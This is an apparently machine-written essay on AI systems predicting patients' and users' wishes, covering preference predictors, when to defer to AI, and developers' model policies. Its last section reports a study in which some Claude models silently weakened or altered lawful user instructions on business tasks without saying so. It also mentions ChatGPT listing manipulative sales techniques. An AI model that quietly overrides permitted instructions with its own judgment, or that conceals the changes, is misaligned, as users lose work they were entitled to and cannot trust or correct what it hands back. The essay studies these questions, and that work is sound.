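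The P4 would predict which treatment the patient would want, how the patient would want others to decide (for example, how much say the family should have), and how certain the patient would be. Its main advantage over a predictor based on population data should be with patients who have unusual preferences. If most young women in S's condition would refuse artificial feeding, the population-based predictor would probably predict that S would too. A P4 might predict from her own writing that she would want it continued.

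### The first working predictor

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) built the first working predictor, which was not a language model trained on a patient's writing. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of health and ageing, the source of the figures on partners above. One model used demographic facts, another used data that a hospital would probably have on record, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. Each model predicted whether the person would want CPR.

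All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners. The best averaged 70.6% over five tests on people whose answers were not in its training data. Of the 667 people Meier and colleagues studied, 63.3% wanted CPR. If the proportion was similar in the larger sample, always guessing yes would have scored about 63%, so using information about the person improved accuracy by only about seven points. The comparison may also be a little unfair to the partners, because the survey let them say they had no idea, while a model always gives an answer.

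The models' predictions counted as correct when they matched the answer someone had given to a question about an imaginary event. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues analysed 1,469 respondents to the Swiss survey and warn that such answers may not match people's wishes if they rest on false beliefs about how many patients survive CPR. Fewer than one in five patients whose hearts stop in hospital live to go home. Someone who says yes to CPR because they think most patients survive is in the same position as Ruth with her cereal, and an accurate model would predict yes despite the mistaken belief behind it.

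The survey also asked about CPR in the person's *current* state of health, whereas relatives of a patient like S need to know what the patient would want after a catastrophe. Meier and colleagues call it inconsistent to want CPR but refuse life-prolonging treatment. But the survey's question about life-prolonging treatment described someone unlikely to regain their faculties, so a healthy person could sensibly want CPR now and refuse treatment in that condition. A predictor has to distinguish between the two situations.

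Evidence for more personalised predictors is thinner. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4, now an old model, 28 treatment choices by each of 50 synthetic patients and had it predict 20 more. It was right 70.5% of the time. The synthetic patients were generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. In a later paper, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the researchers say it remains unclear whether such models can predict how individuals differ. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project at the National University of Singapore's medical school, reports 86.7% agreement between an early prototype and its users. We can't tell how much of that agreement comes from personalisation without knowing how often users would have agreed with a single standard answer.

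Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, also cite the 85% that Park and colleagues' twins scored on a social survey, and say that a similar figure in medicine would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers, while the surrogates' 68% has no such adjustment. If patients repeated their own answers 80% of the time, surrogates would also score 85% on the twins' scale (0.68/0.80).

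Nobody can directly check a prediction against what the patient would have chosen, which is the test that matters most. Earp and colleagues explain that patients who stay unconscious or die can't confirm a prediction, and the illness may have changed those who recover so much that they would now answer differently. Earp and colleagues propose comparing relatives and predictors on imaginary situations and, where possible, on patients who gave their answers shortly before losing the ability to decide. This would show which method better predicts what people say, but people may choose differently when the situation is real.

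### Whether the patient's reasons matter

Some critics would object to a predictor even if it were always right. Philosophers including Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin hold that respecting a patient's autonomy means deciding for reasons the patient would have accepted. If S would have refused artificial feeding because of her beliefs about dignity, then on this view, withholding it because a computer predicted her refusal from her age and postcode does not respect her autonomy.

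Earp and colleagues reply that this sets a higher standard for a machine than for a relative. Suppose a family knows that their grandfather would refuse treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, but has no idea why. They would still respect him by following his wish. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a surrogate must understand the patient's reasons. But the family knows about the wish because he had it and presumably told them. The objection is about cases where a program infers a wish that nobody has heard of, which the grandfather's case does not settle.

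Other critics doubt that a language model trained on someone's writing could get the answer right for more than superficial reasons. Earp and colleagues report that Gligorov and Randall argue that good prediction requires reconstructing a person's beliefs, desires and fears and how they fit together, and that a model could imitate the person's prose without doing this. Starke and Jox, who later helped to build the Swiss predictor, worried that a fine-tuned model might default to the most common view in its original training data. This worry is reasonable, since digital twins have shown the same tendency.

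Earp and colleagues treat this as a technical problem, to be solved by building and testing predictors. They are right that a machine needn't have inner experience to be useful here. But the tests would have to show whether a predictor has modeled the patient's reasons or only copied their remarks. Suppose a woman has often written that she would rather die than depend on other people, and her reason is that she dreads being a burden on her daughter. If the daughter has since died, the remark may no longer apply. Researchers could ask people, while they are able to answer, about pairs of situations that differ only in something that matters to them, and check whether the prediction changes when the answer does. A predictor could have a high average score on ordinary questions and still fail this test.

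Earp and colleagues also suggest that a predictor could show its evidence. For example, it might cite a June 1990 email in which John told Jack he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. Relatives could then check the email and decide how much weight to give it. But if the email itself persuades them, it is unclear what the prediction adds.

### Showing the evidence instead

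*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) presents that question as a dilemma. If the patient's emails and messages contain evidence of what they would want, the family could look at it directly. If they don't, the model will rely on patterns learned from other people, as the older predictor did, but the family will think the prediction reflects the patient's own views. Marchegiani imagines a model that has learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support, and so predicts that a patient who does both would refuse it.

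Marchegiani's main example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and, if she survives, will be completely paralysed. Alice spent most of her life in a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and often wrote in support of that view. Recently she told a close friend that she doubted it, but she kept repeating it to her family for fear of their judgment. A model fine-tuned on her writing would favour what she wrote most often, so it would probably predict that she wants to stay on life support. It would also lose the context of whom she was talking to.

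Marchegiani would replace the P4 with a *Patient Preference Retriever*. It would search the patient's records for passages relevant to the decision and show them word for word, with their dates, sources and context, sorted into those for and against treatment. The family and doctors would then weigh them. Marchegiani acknowledges that this could invade privacy, since a search for Alice's views on life support could show her family evidence of an affair, and quoting her messages also exposes the people she wrote to. A person bound by confidentiality could check the passages first.

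For cases like Alice's, this is clearly better than a bare verdict, because a relative can see that her doubts were recent and private. But the dilemma leaves out patients whose records contain many weak clues and no statement about treatment. Someone might have written for years about coping with an injury, nursing their father and living alone. No single passage would answer the question, but a predictor that combined many passages might do better than a tired relative reading forty excerpts. Nobody has tested whether it would.

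Retrieval also involves more inference than Marchegiani allows. In the sample output, the program counts Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence against life support, and her remark that her faith is a big part of who she is as evidence for it. Neither mentions life support, so the program has to rely on what donors and believers usually want, which is the kind of generalisation Marchegiani wanted to avoid. Here, at least, the family can see this generalisation and disagree with it.

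Even a quotation may not have the authority of a decision. Marchegiani discusses Marco Annoni's argument that respecting someone's autonomy means following preferences they expressed through an act of self-determination. Funer and Hempeler cite a similar point by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who say an advance directive is more than good evidence of what a patient would choose. By signing it, the patient makes a choice, much as someone who signs a will leaves a house to someone.

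Funer and Hempeler conclude that AI should also help people write directives, so that fewer patients need predictions. Earp and colleagues answer that health systems have promoted directives for decades with little success, and cite a review that found no evidence that such planning makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Both can be right, since some patients will lack usable directives for the foreseeable future.

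### Whether to ask what the patient would have chosen

Earp and colleagues change the predictor's aim in response to a criticism from Ben Schwan. They agree that it should predict the choice that best fits a patient's values, which this report calls an endorsed wish, rather than forecast the choice the patient would make. For example, if a patient refused an intravenous drug while awake because they were terrified of needles, doctors should not withhold the drug for that reason once the patient is unconscious.

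But the proposed tests still compare predictions with people's answers about imaginary situations. If the patient with the phobia says in a questionnaire that they would refuse the drug, a predictor that gives the same answer counts as correct, even though Earp and colleagues would want doctors to disregard that answer. To test for what Earp and colleagues now say they want, researchers would have to give people the facts and time to reflect, and then ask which of their fears they would want a doctor to ignore.

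The philosopher Daniel Brudney doubts that even a correct prediction of what a patient would choose should settle how they are treated. Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025), in *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, describe his example of two Jehovah's Witnesses who would both refuse a blood transfusion. One has been devout for many years. The other is a recent convert who is not especially devout and has belonged to several faiths. On the usual standard, neither should receive blood. Brudney holds that the predicted refusal carries much more weight for the devout patient. It matters how long someone has held a value, how well it fits with their other values, how far they endorsed it on reflection, and how committed to it they were.

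Brudney's argument challenges the moral claim in substituted judgment, so better predictions do not answer it. A predictor could be 99% sure that both men would refuse, and the doctors would still have to decide whether to treat them alike. The argument is persuasive about the convert if he can no longer exercise self-determination and only his good is still at stake. It is harder to accept if one thinks he was entitled to make a choice that others found shallow, since doctors would have had to respect his refusal the day before. Brudney's standard also requires evidence of how deeply someone held a belief, and relatives may judge that as badly as they judge treatment wishes.

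Moore and colleagues suggest that relatives may gain something from struggling with the question together, even if they can't answer it accurately. Some families would value this, while others would find it a torment. An accurate predictor might take the struggle away. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises the worry that doctors and relatives might feel morally or even legally bound to follow its predictions, and so be unable to do what they believe is best for the patient.

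Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using predictions for best-interest decisions, which are common in intensive care. They argue that predictors could make these decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent, even if impersonal data have no place in substituted judgment. This is a sensible way to avoid the objection about reasons. If the standard is what a reasonable person would want, then what thousands of people in similar circumstances want is relevant evidence, and it need not be presented as the patient's own view. Popular preferences can still rest on mistakes, such as overestimating the success of CPR, so a best-interest predictor would need data from people who knew how likely treatments were to work.

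### When the patient is awake and disagrees

Suppose Ruth has kidney failure, and a predictor trained on years of her emails gives a 90% chance that she would accept dialysis. If she is unconscious and has left no instructions, the prediction is a reason to start treatment. Suppose instead that she is awake, understands her situation and refuses. The prediction is as accurate as before, but the doctors are not allowed to act on it. An adult who is able to decide may refuse treatment even if others think the refusal unwise, and treating her anyway could be an assault.

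Her refusal is her choice, not an estimate of it to be compared with the program's for accuracy. Her relatives' guesses were only a substitute for that choice. She may be among the one in ten whom the predictor gets wrong, or she may have changed her mind or be frightened. No one can tell from the number which of these is true, but she can say. If her doctor found an email in which she wrote that she would put up with a lot for a few more years, it would be reasonable to show it to her and ask whether she still felt that way. If she said no, her doctor should accept her refusal.

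The needle case is awkward here. A patient who refuses an injection out of terror is entitled to keep refusing while awake and able to decide, yet on Earp and colleagues' account doctors should give the injection once the patient is unconscious. One defence is that an unconscious patient no longer feels the fear. That works for needles but not for beliefs. A woman who refuses a transfusion on religious grounds, and whose emails suggest that she would give up the religion on reflection, still holds her belief when she loses consciousness. If predictions of her deeper values could then override her refusal, doctors could get around it by waiting until she was unconscious.

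When a patient has some capacity to decide but not full capacity, their own words count but may not be decisive. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss Hannah, a 12-year-old based on a real British patient, who needs a heart transplant after chemotherapy has damaged her heart. She understands that she will probably die without it, refuses it and says she won't change her mind. They argue that if an AI could predict with near certainty that she would come to regret refusing, this would be a reason to oppose her refusal, though not a conclusive one. The prediction would be evidence about her best interests. Relying on it could not be substituted judgment in the adult sense, because it concerns values she may have one day, not values she held when she was last able to decide.

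The real Hannah did change her mind, had the transplant and said at 18 that she was glad. Her gladness supports prediction less than it seems to, because only a Hannah who had the operation could look back on it at 18. A forecast of gladness therefore describes the person the treatment would produce. Even a correct forecast would not show that it would have been right to force the operation on her. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that overriding a young person may require physical restraint or cause repeated distress, which is a harm in itself. The same applies to a patient with dementia who pulls out a feeding tube they would once have accepted. Earp and colleagues say that doctors should ask such patients about their present wishes, because these are clues to their earlier wishes and may deserve consideration in themselves.

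The best time to use a predictor may be while the patient can still correct it. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that a P4 could draft an advance directive for the person to edit and approve. The person's approval would turn the predictions into instructions. But seeing an AI's ranking can shift people's own rankings towards it, so a tired or hurried patient might sign whatever the draft contained. It would be safer to collect the person's own answers first and then show them only the questions on which the predictor disagrees.

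## When accuracy gives a reason to defer

A patient who is awake can refuse a treatment that an accurate predictor expects her to want, and her doctors must accept that. The law protects few other decisions so firmly. Someone choosing a car or wording an email can let an AI decide, and the AI's record may look like a good reason to do so. How good a reason it is depends partly on arithmetic, which is simplest when there are two options.

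### What a forecaster of choices knows about wishes

Suppose an AI's forecasts match a person's choices at rate a, and those choices match the person's endorsed wishes at rate b. How often do the forecasts match the wishes?

This can happen in two ways. The AI may correctly forecast a choice that the person would stand by. Or two errors may cancel, as when the AI forecasts that Ruth will leave the crisps, and she finishes them but would stand by leaving them. Let x be the share of decisions in which the forecast matches the choice and the choice matches the wish. Then:

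- In a share a − x, the AI correctly forecasts a choice that goes against the wish.
- In a share b − x, the AI fails to forecast a choice that fits the wish.
- In the rest, which is 1 − x − (a − x) − (b − x) = 1 − a − b + x, the errors cancel.

Adding x to the share in which the errors cancel gives

match between forecasts and wishes = 1 − a − b + 2x.

The value of x can't be larger than a or b, and it can't be smaller than a + b − 1 or zero. Putting in these limits gives

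|a + b − 1| ≤ match between forecasts and wishes ≤ 1 − |a − b|.

Suppose there are 100 decisions, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.6. Ruth chooses what she would stand by in 60 of them, and the AI gets 10 of its forecasts wrong. If all 10 errors fall among her 60 good choices, its forecasts match her wishes in 50 decisions. If they all fall among the other 40, its forecasts match her wishes in 70. The forecasts therefore match her wishes in between 50% and 70% of decisions, and the AI's forecasting record can't narrow that range.

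If a is 1, both limits equal b, so the match is exactly 60%. By Ruth's own standard, a perfect forecaster of her choices does no better than she does, though it may still save her time, which is all she wants when it orders milk. An imperfect forecaster can do better than she does only where it mispredicts her choice, so its advantage can't exceed its error rate, 1 − a. An AI that forecasts her choices with 95% accuracy can therefore improve on them by at most 5 percentage points.

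Conversely, an AI that always knew what Ruth would stand by would predict her choices correctly only 60% of the time. Training it to predict her choices better would make it worse at knowing what she wants.

Researchers often measure how well an agent predicts people's choices, but almost never how often people would stand by those choices. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, an agent that had seen people's earlier choices matched 74% of their new ones. If people would stand by 80% of those new choices, the agent could have been right about what they wanted anywhere from 54% to 94% of the time.

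The rate b also varies with the situation. It might be 95% for what Ruth buys in the shop and 20% for what she does with an open bag in the evening. Once somebody has decided that her choices in the shop are the ones to follow, an AI could do better than Ruth does in the evening by predicting what she would choose in the shop and acting on that.

### Who is right when the two disagree

An AI might instead predict directly which wishes a person endorses. Deference matters only when the AI and the person disagree, so the relevant measure is the AI's accuracy in those cases.

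Let A be the AI's accuracy about endorsed wishes, P the person's accuracy when choosing alone, and D the share of decisions on which they disagree. With two options, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. Let u be the share of all decisions in which only the AI is right, and v the share in which only the person is right. Then u + v = D. Decisions that both get right count equally towards A and P, so the difference between A and P comes entirely from the disagreements, and u − v = A − P. Adding the two equations gives u = (D + A − P)/2. The AI's accuracy in disagreements is therefore

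s = u/D = 1/2 + (A − P)/(2D).

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and Ruth 85%, and they disagree on 15% of decisions. In 100 decisions, both are right in 80, both are wrong in 5, only the AI is right in 10, and only Ruth is right in 5. The AI is therefore right in two thirds of their disagreements.

| AI's accuracy | Person's accuracy | Decisions on which they disagree | Disagreements in which the AI is right |
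|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 5% | 100% |
| 90% | 85% | 15% | 67% |
| 90% | 85% | 25% | 60% |
| 90% | 95% | 15% | 33% |

The AI is 90% accurate in every row. Someone who knows their own wishes 95% of the time would be right in two out of three disagreements with it, so a customer can't tell from an advertised accuracy of 90% alone whether to follow the AI over their own view.

A company can count disagreements from its logs, but to estimate A and P it has to test what customers would stand by if they had the facts and time to think. The count can also mislead. If people adjust their choices to fit a prediction, as some participants in the two-box experiments may have done, disagreements become rarer without anyone becoming more accurate.

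### What a mistake would cost

Being right in two thirds of disagreements may not be enough. Let F be the cost of following the AI when it is wrong, and I the cost of ignoring it when it is right. Following it is better on average if (1 − s)F is less than sI, which means

s > F / (F + I).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the AI only has to be right in more than half of the disagreements. Suppose the AI predicts that Ruth would be glad to have sold her late mother's piano, and Ruth wants to keep it. If she keeps it and the AI is right, she loses a little space and money but can sell it next year. Count that loss as 1. If she sells it and the AI is wrong, she can't get it back. Count that loss as 10. She should follow the AI only if it is right in more than 10/11 of such disagreements, or about 91%. If Ruth is right 85% of the time and the two disagree 15% of the time, the AI would need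 an overall accuracy of about 97%.

The stakes reverse if Ruth is about to send an angry email and the AI advises her to wait until morning. Sending an email she regrets is ten times as bad as waiting needlessly, so the advice is worth following if it is right more than one time in eleven. The AI's advice to wait could be useful even if it knew Ruth's wishes much less well than she does.

A person can often make a decision easier to reverse, for instance by hiring a car for a week before buying one or by putting the piano in storage. This makes a mistake less serious, and a trial also gives them evidence about what they want. But how serious a mistake would be depends partly on what the person values. An AI that underestimates how much Ruth cares about the piano will underestimate both her wish to keep it and how bad selling it would be for her, so she should not rely on the AI's estimate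 of the stakes.

### Raz on authority

A reason to follow someone's advice in one decision is weaker than authority, which means that the other person's judgment should replace one's own. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of what gives someone authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). His *normal justification thesis* holds that the usual way to show that someone has authority over a person is to show that the person would probably act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following the other's directives than by deciding alone.

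Raz compares an authority to an arbitrator. When two people ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute, the arbitrator should decide based on the reasons that already apply to them. The two people should then act on the ruling instead of weighing those reasons again, because otherwise there would have been no point in asking.

On this account, authority depends on the person and the subject. A pharmacist may have authority over most customers about which medicines to combine, but not over a customer who is an expert in drug interactions. If an AI is right about Ruth's endorsed wishes 90% of the time and she is right 85% of the time, following it would give her five more decisions in every hundred that she would stand by, so it seems to meet the thesis for those decisions.

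Raz also recognised a limit, later known as the *independence condition*. Deferring is justified only on matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Ruth might happily let an AI choose her electricity tariff. She might not want it to choose her child's name or her husband, even if it would pick the one she would come to like best. The condition matters much less for an unconscious patient, who cannot decide for herself.

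Raz's condition doesn't specify which matters these are, and people will disagree about them. Some would gladly let an AI choose their clothes, while others enjoy choosing them. An accurate predictor of endorsed wishes should in principle detect this difference, because a person can also endorse a wish to choose for themselves. But a test that only checks whether the AI picked the right option wouldn't detect it. The AI could score 90% on a list of decisions even if Ruth would rather have made half of them herself.

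### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Philosophers have extended Raz's idea from action to belief. One version, which Lange (2025) calls *AI preemptionism* in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, holds that when a reliable AI gives an answer in its field, the user should replace their own reasons with it instead of weighing it alongside them. The main argument for this is that if the AI has a better track record than you, mixing your judgment with its answer will tend to pull you towards your own mistakes.

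Whether that is true depends on whether people can tell which disagreements they are right about. Ruth disagrees with the AI on 15 of 100 decisions, and the AI is right on 10 of those. Suppose she feels certain on 5 of the 15 and is right on 4 of those 5. If she follows the AI except when she feels certain, she gets 93 decisions right, compared with 90 if she always follows it and 85 if she never does. But if she is right on only 1 of the 5, the same rule gets her 87, which is worse than always following the AI. So the argument from the track record holds only for people whose certainty is a poor guide to when they are right.

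Lange rejects preemptionism for other reasons. An AI with a strong record may seem infallible, so users may assume that it has already considered something only they know. AI systems also shape what their users see, and show little of the hesitation or incoherence that would reveal a mistake. And a person who replaces their own reasons with an unexplained answer is left with no reasons.

Lange's alternative is a *total evidence* view, on which the AI's answer is one reason among others. Users should withhold or reconsider their deference if the question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or the user has a reason that the AI plausibly did not consider. Otherwise they should defer.

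Because of that last step, the view differs less from preemptionism than it seems to. In ordinary cases the user still follows the AI, and their own reasons matter mainly as grounds for an exception. The view suits reading X-rays, the kind of expertise Lange has in mind. A doctor with no special information about a scan may do best to accept the answer of a well-tested program. With a person's own wishes, though, the exceptions would cover most cases. Ruth nearly always knows something the AI may not have considered, such as how she felt when she woke up this morning, and no AI has the record of tested accuracy about endorsed wishes that Lange's default requires.

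In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) explain why users find it hard to know when to make an exception. A radiologist can see that a patient has breathed during a scan and knows the image will be unreliable. Most AI systems give no comparable warning, so users have to go by general claims about accuracy. Some then rely on the system too much and others too little.

When an AI judges what a person wants, the one natural warning of a mistake is that the person minds the result. Like regret, this warning won't reveal a mistake that the person shares with the AI, such as Ruth's about the cereal.

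### The case for steering

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, co-author of *Nudge*, argues that AI should do more than wait for people to ask. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2025) describes AI-powered *choice engines*, which use some information about a person to recommend what they should choose. They are meant to help people who lack information or have biases that harm their future selves, while leaving them free to choose otherwise.

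The argument starts from the problems with treating everyone alike. Sunstein cites evidence that graphic warnings on sugary drinks have less effect on people with self-control problems, whom they are meant to help, than on other people. The average person in one large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see the warnings. Calorie labels seem to have a similar weakness. A choice engine could warn only the people who would benefit.

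The main example is Sunstein's case of a car that costs $800 more than the alternative but saves $8,000 over ten years. Many buyers seem to ignore such savings. In one study of American car sales, buyers valued a dollar of future fuel costs at only 16 to 39 cents at the time of purchase. A choice engine could rank the cars "good, better, best" for a particular buyer, with running costs included.

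A choice engine that lists suitable cars is hardly paternalistic. A moderately paternalistic one makes options it rates as bad harder to choose, for example by adding extra clicks or asking whether the buyer is sure. A highly paternalistic one forbids them. Sunstein leans towards freedom of choice because people care about different things, but he thinks serious harm to a person's future self could outweigh this presumption.

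Much of the benefit in the car example comes from knowledge about cars. If a buyer says they want to spend as little as possible over ten years, the engine only has to calculate which car costs least. Deferring to it then is like deferring to an accountant. The engine relies on an assumption about what the buyer wants only when it treats their neglect of the future as a mistake.

The evidence for that claim is mixed, as Sunstein acknowledges. Other studies found that buyers respond to petrol prices when they choose a car, and that people given clear information about fuel economy mostly bought the same cars. They may have ignored the information, or wanted a larger car and thought the fuel worth paying for. Sunstein also assumes that people should count their later well-being as their own, though he notes that someone might regard next year's self as almost a stranger. An engine that corrects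 for short-sightedness applies that assumption to everyone who uses it.

Sunstein also warns that choice engines may know too little about each person, may have biases of their own, or may belong to companies that want to exploit buyers' weaknesses. In 2024, ChatGPT produced ten techniques when asked for a manipulative guide to selling expensive cars, including false urgency and starting with a much more expensive model to make the target price look reasonable. Sunstein wants consumer law to cover such practices. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) repeats the case for choice engines and the warning about them, and adds that illiberal AI already exists.

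Being free to override an engine protects people less when the engine has a strong record. If Ruth can override it with one click but has learned that it is usually right, she may stop checking whether she agrees, and then her freedom to refuse no longer protects her.

### The case for questions

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, the philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025) accepts that people will need AI's help with a growing number of complicated choices, but thinks the help should take a different form. He objects that personalised steering is hard to hold to account. If one person sees a warning about sugar and a neighbour doesn't, they have no shared experience to complain about. Koralus also asks who would buy an assistant that showed them gruesome warnings they disliked. On this argument, personal versions of many existing nudges make sense only if someone other than the user controls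 the AI.

Ruth's case partly answers that question. People who set time limits on their own phones, or buy only small bags of crisps, deliberately put obstacles in the way of their own later choices. Because they choose the obstacles themselves, their behaviour is a good reason to let users write an engine's rules, but a poor reason to let a government or a shop write them.

Koralus would have AI ask questions as a good philosophy tutor does. The tutor makes sure that the student has considered the important questions and does not mind if the student reaches a different conclusion. The aim is a judgment that would stay the same whichever relevant questions the person went on to consider. Koralus calls this *erotetic equilibrium*, from the Greek for questioning.

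For example, a hurried person opens a food delivery app to order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, a choice they would still make after thinking it over. The app displays a large sign showing what is most popular today, and the person orders that instead because they worry about missing out. On reflection, they wouldn't accept popularity as a reason, so the sign has moved them away from equilibrium even though every option was still on the menu.

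A judgment in equilibrium is close to a wish the person endorses. Sunstein's engine would predict that judgment and recommend the result, while Koralus's assistant would help the person reach it. A person may still reach the right answer if the assistant is wrong about where they will end up, but someone who follows a mistaken recommendation from the engine will choose the wrong product.

People can't question everything, and Koralus does not ask them to. Someone with a well-stocked fridge can eat what is in it without further thought, because they already thought about it when they shopped. Ruth's small bags let her do the same, and a few questions about why she bought them would have stopped the smart pantry from replacing them.

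Questions can steer people too. Koralus concedes that a manipulator can look like a philosopher, and that the tutor's own views influence which questions the student hears. Koralus's remedy is that the AI should seek the truth and each user should keep control of the AI. This is reasonable but hard to check from the outside. Even an honest tutor may get a different answer from the student by asking the same questions in a different order.

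The people who most need to reflect may also be the least likely to. Calorie labels are meant to make people think, and they work best on those who already have self-control. A tutor that asks Ruth at ten at night what she really wants from the crisps might have no more effect than the label on the bag. Steering works on people who are not paying attention, which is an advantage but also what makes it objectionable.

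### What happens to the person who defers

Over time, deferring may change how well people judge for themselves. Brendan McCord's *Brave New Nudge*, a Cosmos Institute reply to Sunstein's "Liberal AI", draws on John Stuart Mill's view that people develop judgment by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them. McCord describes a ratchet in which the better the engine does, the more sensible it is to follow it and the less practice people get at choosing, so the engine's advantage grows.

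Suppose that after some years of deferring, Ruth's accuracy about what she would stand by has slipped from 85% to 80%. If she and the AI still disagree on 15% of decisions, then by the formula for disagreements the AI is now right in 83% of their disagreements, up from 67%, although it has not improved. Her reason to defer has become stronger because deferring made her less accurate.

There is evidence that people can lose other skills by relying on AI. McCord cites a study in which high-school students using ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work and 17% lower on an exam without it. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses after relying on AI, and students who had used an AI tool to review each other's work did worse when they lost it. They add that losing a skill is sometimes worth it, as when a programmer writes less code unaided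 but produces better software. Nobody has shown that knowing what one wants fades in the same way. It may be less easily lost, since people practise it daily whether or not they use an AI. But someone who always has a recommendation when choosing a job, a house or a holiday will get less practice in the choices that matter most.

McCord also asks who decides what counts as a bias. An engine that corrects people towards what they would choose if they were informed and unbiased needs a model of that ideal chooser, which its designers supply. A user who follows the engine for years may come to agree with it, and would then sincerely report that it knows what they want.

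An AI adviser could also cite a person's past views to argue against their present one. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz imagines one telling its user that their present view is an outlier because they felt differently on 132 earlier occasions. Queloz worries that the user would find this hard to resist. Benjamin Lang (a different philosopher from Benjamin Lange) replies in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025) that it ought to be hard to resist. If thirty close friends and relatives gave you the same evidence, or you found the same pattern in your own diary, you would take it seriously.

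Lang is right that people shouldn't ignore such a record, but how much it proves depends on what the 132 occasions were. If Ruth has said 132 times, after thinking about it, that she wants to stay near her family, her sudden wish to move abroad may well be a passing mood. If she has eaten meat at 132 dinners and now says she wants to give it up, the record shows only a habit that she already knows about and is trying to break. Even a lasting change of mind is an outlier at first. A careful adviser would show her the record, explain what kind of evidence it is, and ask what has changed.

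### What developers tell their models to do

The companies that build the most widely used assistants have written policies on these questions. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its *Model Spec*, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

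Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage on deeper wishes. It criticises models that follow instructions only literally or aim for immediate approval, and also a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this replaces the person's judgment with the model's. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and may raise these points. For example, it can help someone reflect before sending an email they might regret. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has made.

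This is close to the distinction between evidence and authority. Predicting a wish that the person endorses gives the model a reason to speak up, but no permission to act. Mowshowitz summarises the policy as warning people and then letting them make their own mistakes. He mainly criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which makes them little help with hard cases. The angry email is easy because waiting does almost no harm. A harder case would be an AI agent that has to book something while its owner is asleep, when the owner's instructions and apparent wishes conflict and doing nothing would also do harm.

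Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the Model Spec lists human agency among its values, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. New guidance covers how models should use past conversations and stored memories to understand a user's preferences. Users direct the model within limits set by the app's developer, who works within limits set by OpenAI. A shop that builds an assistant on OpenAI's models can therefore narrow what the assistant does for a customer, regardless of what the customer would endorse.

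Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should look beyond a literal request to the person's underlying goals and unstated standards, without assuming too much about what they really want. Claude may voice concerns about a decision within the user's own life, but should then respect it. If a legal activity is dangerous only to the person who wants to do it, Claude should generally lean towards their autonomy.

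The constitution treats reliance on AI as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can simply supply it. That changes if the person has said they want to improve their own skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence isn't good for them. This standard is sensible and answers part of McCord's worry, but it relies on Claude to predict what the person would endorse on reflection, which is the hardest kind of prediction to check. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), which summarizes the company's study of 1.5 million conversations, reports that the potential for AI to undermine users' own judgment appears to be rising.

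Forethought, a research organisation, has drafted stricter wording for such documents. Its *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* describes the AI as an adviser, "not a decision-maker", and would have it ask clarifying questions before advising on important decisions.

Models don't always follow these documents. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 clear and lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms that the user had already negotiated, and counted how often a model weakened or changed the instructions without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models combined. When 65 of these changes were challenged, the Claude models admitted in about three quarters of cases that they had substituted their own judgment.

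The tasks were business documents, which often affect third parties such as employees and patients, so the models may have been protecting other people rather than guessing at the user's deeper wishes. Users might have accepted some of the changes as improvements, but they had no chance to accept or refuse them. The case for following an AI that wins most disagreements depends on the person knowing there is a disagreement, and someone who receives a quietly altered contract doesn't know.
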